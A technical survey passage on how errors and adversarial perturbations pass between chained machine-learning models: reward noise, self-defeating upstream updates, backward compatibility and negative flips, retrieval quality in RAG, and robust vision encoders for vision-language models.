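Reward errors can do serious damage even when they have no pattern for the language model to exploit. Chen, Han and colleagues reversed a random share of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. With 10% reversed, the final score fell from 32.2% to 18.2%. With 20% reversed, it fell to 13.9%, slightly below the model's score before training. The size of the drop is surprising because right answers still earned more than wrong ones on average. One likely reason is the use of groups of eight answers. If all eight are wrong, correct scoring produces no update. With 10% of rewards reversed, 57% of such groups contain at least one wrong answer that earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely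 to produce similar answers.

Several methods can limit the damage. The usual objective penalises moving far from the starting model, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues stopped training when the language model had moved too far. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also lists combining several reward models and rewarding individual steps of reasoning. Arunkumar and colleagues report that they could predict how a run would fail by auditing the program that computes the reward, then doing a short trial run to see how often the reward reached its maximum. Such a trial takes far less compute than a full run and tests the reward on the answers the language model actually gives.

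## How improving one model in a chain can worsen the models that use its output

Retraining the later models in a serving pipeline often repairs the damage from an upstream update, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu et al.) describes self-defeating improvements, whose damage remains after retraining.

### What makes an improvement self-defeating

Suppose engineers replace an upstream model with a new version and then retrain every model downstream of it in the usual way. Wu and colleagues call the update a self-defeating improvement if

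- the new version's test loss on its own task is no higher than the old one's, and
- at least one downstream model has a higher test loss than before, despite the retraining.

Each model's test data and test loss stay the same throughout. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this definition, which follows the paper's text and examples.)

Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem. If a programmer replaces a sorting routine with a faster one, the rest of the program still works, because a specification defines what the routine must return. A trained model has no such specification. Its test loss measures the average size of its errors, but the performance of downstream models also depends on where those errors occur and their pattern.

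### Three sources of downstream loss

A downstream model's loss is usually higher than the lowest loss possible for its task. Wu and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

excess downstream loss = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error

The upstream error is the loss that even an ideal downstream model would have when working from the upstream model's outputs. The approximation error is the further loss from using a type of downstream model that is too simple to match that ideal. The estimation error is the remaining loss, which arises because training on limited data doesn't find the best model of that type. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of these errors.

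Suppose an upstream model estimates patients' temperatures from thermal images, and a downstream model uses the estimates to flag patients who are ill. Of every 100 patients, 90 are healthy at 37 °C, five have a fever of 40 °C and five are dangerously cold at 34 °C.

The upstream error can rise if the upstream metric doesn't measure what the downstream model needs. Suppose the old model's temperature estimates are all half a degree too high, which a retrained downstream model can correct. The new model estimates 37 °C for everybody. Its average error is only 0.3 degrees, because it is exactly right for 90 patients and three degrees out for ten. But ill and healthy patients now get the same estimate, so no downstream model can use it to find any of the ten. Wu and colleagues give a similar example in which an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike,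 which makes its output worse for a model that identifies breeds.

Suppose the old model is right about everyone except the cold patients, whose temperatures it estimates at 39 °C, while the new model is right about everyone. The downstream model can learn only a single threshold. With the old estimates, a threshold of 38 °C finds all ten ill patients. With the new ones, the ill patients lie on both sides of the healthy ones, so the best single threshold misses five of them and the approximation error rises. A downstream model that could learn two thresholds would find all ten using the new estimates.

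Letting the downstream model learn two thresholds removes the approximation error but can leave an estimation error. Suppose the model has only 20 patients to learn from. With the old estimates, it can roughly place the threshold from one ill patient of either kind, and 88% of such samples contain at least one. With the new estimates, it needs an ill patient of each kind, and only 40% of samples contain both. More training data would solve this problem but not the other two.

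### When two upstream models feed one downstream model

When a downstream model combines two upstream models, part of the upstream error can also arise because one upstream model isn't the best match for the other. Wu and colleagues call this upstream compatibility error. Improving either model changes which model would match it best.

Improving one model can worsen a later model's output if the first model's errors had been cancelling another's. Suppose two models each estimate the distance to a different car, and fog shifts both estimates by the same unknown amount, up to 2 metres in either direction. A third model subtracts one estimate from the other to get the gap between the cars, which cancels the fog error. If engineers then make the first model perfect, the second model's fog error is no longer cancelled, and the estimated gap can be wrong by up to 2 metres. Retraining the third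 model can't remove this error, because it differs from image to image.

An update can also make two models too similar. In the example of the 100 patients, model 1 might flag the five cold patients and wrongly flag two healthy ones, while model 2 flags only the five with a fever. Their accuracies would be 93% and 95%, and a downstream model that flags anyone flagged by either would have an accuracy of 98%. If engineers replaced model 1 with a version that makes the same predictions as model 2, model 1's accuracy would rise to 95%, but the downstream accuracy would fall to 95%.

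Wu and colleagues suggest that such overlaps are likely when the upstream tasks are related. For instance, one model may predict whether a user will click on an advertisement and another whether the user will buy the product. Their predictions may well be correlated, because a user must click on the advertisement to buy through it.

### Better disparity estimates and worse detection

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a realistic system, using KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes. The upstream model compares the images from two cameras mounted side by side and estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far it shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula turns this into depth:

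depth = C / disparity, where C depends on the cameras

The system builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the depths, and separate downstream models use it to detect cars and pedestrians.

The researchers trained a baseline disparity model to minimise the average error in depth and a new version to minimise the average error in disparity. They judged both by disparity error, which was 1.28 for the baseline and 1.21 for the new version. They then trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's outputs. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

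| Task | Detector | Baseline disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse, and one pedestrian detector got much worse. The other pedestrian detector's score hardly changed on this measure, but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored positions on a map seen from above. Perfect disparities would greatly improve every detector, so upstream accuracy matters, but the new model was not more accurate in the places that affect detection.

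The reason is that the same error in disparity matters much more for distant objects. With C = 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating it by one pixel puts the object 0.26 metres too far away. At 40 metres the disparity is 10 pixels, and the same mistake puts the object 4.4 metres too far away. Training on depth error therefore forces a model to be careful about distant points, while training on disparity error does not. For points within 20 metres, the new model's disparity error was 1.21, compared with 1.32 for the baseline. For points further away it was 1.20, compared with about 1.1. (One of the paper's captions has this the wrong way round, but the numbers and the text agree.)

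Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in car detection to a higher upstream error, because most cars in the data are fairly far away, where the new model is worse. The differences in the car results are small, at about one point each, and have no error bars, but they are in the same direction for both detectors and both scoring methods. Whether the new model counts as an improvement also depends heavily on the metric. It had an advantage because it was judged by the same error it was trained to minimise. If the researchers had judged both versions by depth error, the baseline would probably have scored better, and they would not have made the update.

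Pedestrian detection is the more surprising case. The test only counts pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is better. But the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. When the researchers removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, the new disparity model gave better results than the baseline:

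| Pedestrian detector, trained only on nearby pedestrians | Baseline disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The loss therefore came from the downstream model's approximation or estimation error, although the experiment doesn't show which. The remedy only partly worked. Frustum PointNet ended up 3 points better than before the update, but Point-RCNN's 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 it originally reached with the baseline and all the training data.

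### Updates that leave the rest of the system unchanged

Engineers often can't retrain the downstream part at all. It may belong to another company, or it may be a handwritten rule. In that case an update can do damage simply by moving errors to new places. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, propose two scores to measure this:

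- backward trust compatibility: the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right
- backward error compatibility: the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 inputs right, and the new one gets 90 right but fails on six of those 80. The first score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, is 74/80, or 92.5%. The second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, is 4/10, or 40%. An accurate new model can have a high first score even when most of its errors are new, which is why Srivastava and colleagues recommend reporting both.

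Their main example is a finance department that checks scanned receipts for fraud. It uses a character-recognition model from another supplier, and keeps a list of fake company names such as "G00gle", with zeros in place of the letter o. The supplier retrains the model on five times as much data, but the people who labelled the new images often confused zero with o, and i with l. In a simulation with a quarter of these labels swapped, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. The two compatibility scores were 89% and 71%, which means that about 7% of all characters had gone from right to wrong. These errors were concentrated in a few characters:

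| Character | Accuracy of old model | Accuracy of new model |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 89% | 10% |
| Lower-case l | 77% | 17% |
| Upper-case Z | 79% | 21% |

The model got worse at reading the capital Z even though nobody had swapped that letter's labels. To estimate the effect on the fraud check, Srivastava and colleagues assumed that the model must read every character of a fake name correctly and that its errors are independent. The chance of reading both zeros in "G00gle" correctly then falls from 0.89², or 79%, to 0.10², or 1%. For "Nlke", the chance of missing the fraud rises from 55% to 86%. The old model would already have missed "G00gle" 85% of the time, which made it a poor basis for such a list, so the example is better as an illustration than as an estimate of real losses.

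Checking accuracy on each class separately would have revealed this problem, but that check can miss others. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues gave wrong labels to some reviews of comedy films before retraining a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. At some noise levels, the retrained model was more accurate on both classes but less accurate on comedies. A supplier who didn't already suspect comedies could find the problem by looking at the reviews that only the retrained model got wrong. At one noise level, 59.5% of these were about comedies.

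Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the training data stays the same. The researchers trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data with different random seeds. The first and second models both averaged 70.5% accuracy, but only 78.3% of the second model's errors were also made by the first.

### Why people can do worse with a better model

A person may also use the model's output. Users learn when to trust a model, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Srivastava and colleagues credit Bansal and colleagues with introducing backward compatibility for this case.

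Suppose half of a model's cases are simple and half are complex. The old model is always right on simple cases and wrong on 20% of complex ones, so its accuracy is 90%. A user who has noticed this checks every complex answer and corrects the mistakes, so no errors remain. The new model is wrong on 3% of both kinds, which raises its accuracy to 97%. The user still checks only the complex cases and misses the errors on simple ones, which are 1.5% of all cases. The user could learn the new pattern eventually, but rare, evenly spread errors are hard to learn from.

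Bansal and colleagues proposed a training loss that adds a penalty for mistakes on examples the old model got right:

loss = L + λ × L on examples that the old model classified correctly

L is the ordinary classification loss, and a higher λ makes the new model more compatible. When Srivastava and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with some car and truck labels swapped, both compatibility and overall accuracy improved. But accuracy on cars and trucks was often lower than on the other classes, and it never matched that of a model trained without the swapped labels.

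### Positive-congruent training

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that a model classifies correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. An update can cause many negative flips even when accuracy doesn't change. Two copies of the same ImageNet network, trained from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but gave different answers for 10.4% of the images. If the flips are equally common in both directions, switching from one copy to the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of images. Moving from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

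A developer could reduce the rate to zero by keeping the old model, but this would prevent any progress. Ordinary distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, has a milder version of the same drawback because it also passes on the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore use focal distillation, which imitates the old model mainly where it was right:

loss = L + (α + β × c) × distance between the two models' outputs

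Here c is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. With β = 0, this is ordinary distillation. The table gives results for retraining the same type of network on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs:

| Training of the new model | ImageNet error | ImageNet negative flips | iNaturalist error | iNaturalist negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
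| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% | 41.06% | 7.77% |
| Extra weight on examples the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 45.47% | 11.07% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 41.78% | 2.71% |
| Ensembles as both old and new model | 25.98% | 1.70% | 35.42% | 2.01% |

Focal distillation removes almost two thirds of the negative flips but lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on iNaturalist. The second row uses essentially the same loss as Bansal and colleagues. That loss helped only slightly on ImageNet and clearly did harm on iNaturalist, so its success on CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to carry over to harder tasks. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, do best on every measure, but they have about 16 times as many parameters, and Yan and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for large-scale use.

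The new model in this experiment was no more accurate on average than the old one, so the result doesn't show how much of a real improvement would remain if a better model were trained to imitate the old one. Fewer negative flips also wouldn't guarantee better results downstream. In the KITTI system, for example, the size and location of the depth errors mattered, and a count of flips measures neither.

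Developers have since extended the idea beyond image classifiers. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", where an updated model loses robustness that the old model had. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now use negative flips to measure what language models lose through version updates and preference training.

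### How better retrieval can mislead a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common type of language-model pipeline, a retriever finds passages in a collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Developers can measure how highly the retriever ranks relevant passages without running the language model. They usually keep the same language model when they replace the retriever, so the replacement is closer to an update without retraining than to the case Wu and colleagues define.

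A better retriever could do harm because the irrelevant passages it still returns may be more misleading. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading an irrelevant passage is by giving it to a language model with the question and an instruction to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting on average. This makes sense because a good reranker should rank an irrelevant passage highly only if it closely resembles a relevant one, and that resemblance may well mislead the language model too.

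The researchers then gave seven language models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with an irrelevant passage. A highly distracting passage reduced accuracy by 6 to 11 points, while a weakly distracting one usually reduced it much less. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 80.6% with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage added and 73.9% with a highly distracting one added.

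These figures can be used to estimate roughly when a better retriever would lower the system's accuracy. Suppose the old retriever finds the right passage for 70% of questions and adds only weak distractors. Suppose also that the language model never answers correctly without the right passage. The system's accuracy is then 0.70 × 80.1%, or 56%. If the new retriever adds strong distractors instead, it has to find the right passage for at least 76% of questions to match that accuracy. A small gain in retrieval could therefore lower the final accuracy, but a large one would outweigh the distraction. Real retrievers differ less in their distractors than this example assumes.

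Fine-tuning the language model can help. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 800 questions with deliberately distracting passages, and its accuracy on a separate set of questions from the same source was 42.8%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on ordinary search results and 37.9% without fine-tuning.

### Whether better retrieval gives worse answers in practice

*Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave Llama-3-8B the top result from several retrievers and found that weaker retrievers led to more accurate final answers than stronger ones on PubHealth, a set of health claims to check, and ARC, a set of school science questions. On ordinary question answering, better retrieval generally led to better answers. The retrievers were designed to find passages that answer questions, so their scores are probably less informative on other kinds of tasks.

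Retrieving more passages can also reduce accuracy. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), the share of claims for which the search returned at least one misleading document rose from 21.3% with one document to 44.8% with five, and accuracy tended to fall. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model could perform worse with passages than without them. The passages helped with questions it couldn't answer before but made it fail on about half of those it could, for a net loss of 3.0 points. With perfect retrieval, the net effect was a gain of 4.2 points, so improving the retriever helped in this case.

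The broadest comparison is by Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, who combined 15 retrieval systems with several ways of writing answers. They scored each retrieval system by how many of the facts needed for a full answer appear near the top of its results, with less credit for repeats. They scored the final answers by the share of those facts that they included with a proper citation. The table gives the correlation between the two scores across the 15 retrieval systems:

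| How the system searches | Long reports on news | Shorter questions |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Three searches | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Ten searches, then extraction of facts | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.29 | – |

All the correlations are positive, so they give no sign that better retrieval generally makes answers worse. The correlation is weaker in most systems that search several times, perhaps because the language model can rephrase its queries until even a poor retriever finds something useful. With only 15 retrieval systems, though, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

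When Samuel and colleagues repeated the test with videos instead of text, better retrieval across ten systems went with answers that covered fewer of the required facts (a correlation of −0.58) but were more factually accurate (0.65). Adding a reranker improved retrieval for all five basic search models. For four of them, it lowered coverage by 1.4 to 2.6 points and raised factual accuracy by 3 to 10 points. The researchers suspect that the language model already knew about the events, which were major news stories, and used the videos mainly to check what it knew. Whether the better retriever is worse overall depends on whether the developer cares more about coverage or accuracy, and most people would probably accept this exchange.

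A more relevant retrieval metric doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of retriever either. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026, *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*) compared the usual relevance scores with scores that give credit only for passages containing evidence for the answer. They used each metric to choose among 11 retrieval systems, then scored answers on topics not used in the choice by the share of essential facts that each answer fully supported.

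Choosing by the new metric made almost no difference with the standard instructions to the language model, changing the answers' scores by −0.007 as scored by one judging model and +0.002 by another. With instructions encouraging it to cover more distinct facts, the scores rose by 0.058 and 0.032. This resembles the downstream approximation error described by Wu and colleagues, because the evidence was more useful in both cases but the language model's answers improved in only one. The test covered only 18 topics, so a gain or loss of up to about 0.05 is possible with the standard instructions. Ghosh and colleagues also tried to predict from the retrieval scores which systems would give better answers on a new topic, but all 60 of their linear models did worse than predicting the average.

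Improvements can also overlap. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested 450 configurations of RAG systems. The three changes that most improved retrieval separately should together have raised the retrieval score by 47%, but a system with all three improved by only 17%. One reason is that a reranker already removes some of the bad results that another change was meant to prevent. Gains in faithfulness, meaning how well the passages support the answer, added up much better, with a predicted gain of 28% and an actual gain of 32%. Levy and colleagues had predicted that interactions between components would explain at least a fifth of the variation in faithfulness, but the interactions explained less.

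Retrieval quality and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.01 across matched configurations, so a developer who tuned only the retriever would have learned nothing about faithfulness. Faithfulness was highest with the automatic checks for hallucination and answer quality switched off, because a failed check triggered a revision that could discard good evidence. In one case, a revision discarded 14 of the 15 retrieved passages.

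## How input perturbations pass from an early model to the final output

An upstream update can harm a pipeline by accident, and an attacker can try to harm one deliberately by making a small change to the first model's input that leads to a wrong final output. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how much each stage enlarges or reduces that change.

### How sensitivity multiplies along a chain

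A model's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change to its input. For a model f, it is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If a second model with constant M uses the output of f, the final output can change by at most M × K times the change in the input.

Suppose the constants are 5 and 4, and an attacker can change the input by up to 0.01. The first model's output can then change by up to 0.05 and the second's by up to 0.2. If the pipeline answers "yes" to scores above 0.5 and the score is 0.65, the margin is only 0.15, so the attacker might be able to reverse the answer. If the first model's constant were 3 instead, the score could change by at most 3 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.12. It couldn't fall below 0.53, so the attacker couldn't reverse the answer.

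Only the product of the two constants matters, so lowering the second from 4 to 2.4 would give the same protection. Making either model less sensitive may also make it less accurate. If the first model has a constant of 3, its outputs for two inputs 0.01 apart can be no more than 0.03 apart, even if the correct outputs are 0.05 apart. A team that tuned only for this model's accuracy might prefer the version with a constant of 5, and so use up the safety margin of a later stage it never tests.

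The true change is often much smaller than the bound, partly because the bound combines the worst case of each stage, and these may not occur together. Suppose the first model turns an input x into two numbers, 5x and x, and the second model multiplies the second number by 4 and ignores the first. If one measures a change by the number that changes most, the constants are again 5 and 4, so the bound for an input change of 0.01 is 0.2. But the final output is 4x, which changes by only 0.04. The gap can be very large in long chains, since the bound for ten stages with a constant of 2 each is 1,024 times the input change.

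A constant also has to hold for every input, while the model may be much less sensitive near a particular photograph. A stage that turns a score into "yes" or "no" has no finite constant, because a tiny change at the threshold can reverse the answer. Away from the threshold, this stage removes small changes completely. A bound that exceeds the margin therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

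### Later stages that correct an attacked model

Calculating how far each stage's output can move for each input gives a tighter guarantee. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this for a two-stage pipeline. In the first stage, neural networks called sensors each give a probability for one statement, such as "this is a gorilla". The second stage combines these probabilities using weighted logical rules. An attacker cannot change the final answer if they can move each sensor's probability only within a known range and no combination of values in those ranges moves the final probability across 50%.

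To find the ranges, they used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ. If the averaged probability is p, an attacker who can change the image by an overall length r can lower it at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 90%, this is 61% if r equals σ and 24% if r is twice as large. Without help from other sensors, the answer would be safe against the smaller change but not the larger one.

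Rules that link the sensors' outputs can sometimes stop an attack on one sensor from succeeding. Suppose one sensor detects cats, another detects animals of any kind, and a strict rule excludes "a cat but not an animal". For a photograph of a road sign, an attacker raises the "cat" probability from 10% to 80%, while "animal" stays at 5%. The combination "cat and animal" has a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and "no cat" has a weight of 0.2. The final probability of a cat is therefore 0.04/(0.04 + 0.2), or 17%, and the attack fails. If the attacker could also raise "animal" to 80%, the final probability would be 76%.

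Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 25 sensors for 18 kinds of primate and seven wider groups. The rules stated, for example, that every gorilla is a great ape and that nothing is both a monkey and a lemur. The table gives the share of test cases with a guaranteed correct answer, for σ = 0.12:

| Overall length of the change | Sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
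| 0.12 | 10% | 88.5% | 57.2% |
| 0.12 | 50% | 62.4% | 57.1% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 78.9% | 23.4% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 35.9% | 22.7% |

The rules also raised accuracy on clean images from 96.4% to 96.7%. Stronger smoothing noise (σ = 0.50) lowered accuracy without the rules to 93.7%, a familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness within the sensors. The rules recovered 0.6 points of the lost accuracy.

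The large gains in the 10% rows depend on an attacker who reaches only a few sensors. This might be realistic for a system with several cameras, but if all the sensors process the same photograph, an attacker who alters it alters every sensor's input. A stable answer can also be wrong, so the 94.2% of cases in the first row where the pipeline's answer was provably stable may include errors.

In a second test, on news about share prices, Yang, Zhao and colleagues attacked every sensor. Separate language models extracted a company's closing price, the percentage change and whether the price had risen. If yesterday's price was $50, today's is $48 and the reported change is a fall of 4%, then misreading yesterday's price as $40 conflicts with the other two facts. When the attack lowered the sensors' confidence in their preferred answers by 0.5, the guaranteed share was 100% with the rules and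 94.7% without them. When it lowered confidence by 0.9, the shares were 58.8% and 38.4%. The attack changed the sensors' outputs directly, so the test measures how well the second stage corrects errors, not how easily someone could cause them by editing the news.

### Helper models for reading road signs

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi et al., 2021) adds helper models to a road-sign classifier. The helpers detect simpler properties, such as shape and colour. Some properties are necessary for a class (a stop sign must be octagonal), and others are sufficient (a sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign). The pipeline combines the main model's answer with the helpers' answers and gives more weight to helpers that remain reliable under attack.

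They proved that many mediocre helpers can make up for a fragile main model. In a simplified case, the main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n helpers of each kind, which give a correct signal with probability a and a false alarm with probability b. The pipeline's accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked inputs, is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(a − b)²)

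With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, this is 78% for three helpers of each kind and 99.3% for ten. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true class and whether the input was attacked. That is a strong assumption, because an attacker who knows all the models can look for one change that causes errors in all of them.

The helpers worked very well against physical attacks on stop signs:

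| Main model | Alone, clean | Alone, attacked | With helpers, clean | With helpers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 97.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Adversarial training, budget 32/255 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 100% | 90% |

All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have used only 40 images. The gains were smaller for attacks that alter every pixel slightly. At 8/255, the helpers raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.3%.

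These attacks used full knowledge of the main model but did not target the helpers, so the helpers received images altered to fool a different network. Gürel and colleagues also attacked the pipeline using a model trained to imitate it, and still found the pipeline more robust than the main model alone. But an attack with direct access to all the models would be a stricter test, and the independence assumption is least plausible under that kind of attack.

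### Protecting the vision encoder with FARE

Many vision-language models get all their information about an image from one network, the vision encoder. LLaVA, an open system that answers questions about pictures, uses the encoder from CLIP. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. If an attacker makes the embeddings of a street image resemble those of a beach, the language model has no other information about the image to check them against.

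The obvious remedy is to make the encoder robust, which an earlier method, TeCoA, does with adversarial training on labelled ImageNet photographs. It trains the encoder until the embedding of an altered goldfish picture is closer to the text "A photo of a goldfish" than to the texts for the other classes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identify two ways this harms the rest of the system. The loss involves only the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, while LLaVA uses its length too. TeCoA's loss is the same for the embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8), but the language model would receive values twice as large from the second.

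Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a fixed copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains a new one, φ, to minimise

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖², where the maximum is over all images x′ within ε of x

The target is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The permitted choices of x′ include the unaltered image, so a small loss keeps the new embedding close to the target whether or not someone has altered the image. If the loss for an image is 0.04, for example, the new embedding is within 0.2 of the original one. The language model therefore receives almost the same input as before and does not need retraining.

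Closeness also preserves CLIP's ability to match pictures with captions. CLIP measures a match by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this changes by at most

2 × (distance between the old and new image embeddings) / (length of the longer one)

If the embeddings are 0.5 apart and the longer one has length 10, no cosine can change by more than 0.1. A caption whose cosine was more than 0.2 above the next highest will therefore still be the best match. This is not guaranteed for new images, because FARE can only make the loss small on its training images and searches for the maximum with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

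The researchers put the new encoders into LLaVA without changing anything else. The scores below average two captioning and two question-answering tests:

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
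| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beats TeCoA in every column, and its advantage is much larger on clean images, as expected from a loss that preserves the original embeddings. The averages are rough because they mix percentages of correct answers with CIDEr, a captioning score that measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, TeCoA trained at 4/255 was slightly better than FARE under the 4/255 attack (31.7% against 30.5%).

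The trade-off remains with FARE. Judged by the averages alone, the original CLIP is the best choice if attackers alter fewer than about 21% of images at 4/255. FARE trained at 2/255 is best between about 21% and 50%, and FARE trained at 4/255 is best above that. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 completely resisted attacks that try to make LLaVA output a particular text, such as a link to a fraudulent website.

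The same encoders also work in OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lowered OpenFlamingo's clean average only from 53.0 to 51.4 and raised its average under attack from 0.4 to 11.9. This compatibility is FARE's main practical advantage, and the training takes only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

### Robust encoders that learned from web data

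Staying close to CLIP may also limit how robust the encoder can become. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the fine-tuned encoders did much worse on datasets other than ImageNet. On clean photographs, FARE trained at 4/255 classified 63.8% of car models correctly, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP. Under attack, FARE's accuracy fell to 12.7%. The researchers suspect that training on ImageNet alone causes overfitting.

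They therefore trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start, on captioned images from the web. On the car photographs, it reached 91.7% accuracy on clean images and 88.0% under attack. It did worse on satellite images, with 37.8% accuracy on clean images and 5.0% under attack; CLIP's accuracy on the clean satellite images was 62.6%. Training took about a week on a large cluster of specialised chips.

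An encoder like this has its own embeddings, so developers have to train the rest of the system to use them. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust-LLaVA* with AdvXL-H, an encoder from UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). AdvXL-H was adversarially trained first on captioned web images and then on labelled ImageNet photographs. On two captioning tests and one set of questions, the new system averaged 41.4 under attack at 4/255, compared with 21.1 for a system with FARE. Without an attack, it averaged 64.5, compared with 72.9 for the FARE system.

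A broader comparison, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026), suggests that most of this loss is avoidable. Malik, Naseer and Khan trained LLaVA with several encoders, including two called AdvXLCLIP that had only the web training. The strongest attack in the table used a budget of 8/255 and several correct answers per image, then attacked the surviving images again. The text questions are about writing in a picture.

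| Encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 100.0 | 44.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

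AdvXLCLIP-H almost matches the original CLIP on clean images and is far more robust. Compared with AdvXL-H, it scores 17 points higher in clean captioning and 11 points higher under the strongest attack. A natural explanation is that training on ImageNet labels rewards an encoder for distinguishing a thousand kinds of object and lets it discard everything else. AdvXLCLIP-H's clean score on the text questions is twice AdvXL-H's, which fits this explanation because reading helps little in classifying objects.

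The comparison may not isolate the ImageNet step, however. Malik, Naseer and Khan call the AdvXLCLIP encoders versions of AdvXL without that step, but UCSC-VLAA's repository offers only encoders that have been through it, and none of size L. AdvXLCLIP-H may in fact be ΔCLIP, which has the same size and gave nearly the same clean scores in LLaVA. If so, the two encoders differ in several other ways:

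| | AdvXL-H | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels | 5.12 billion at 112 × 112 |
| Second run | 38.4 million at 224 × 224 | 512 million at 224 × 224 |
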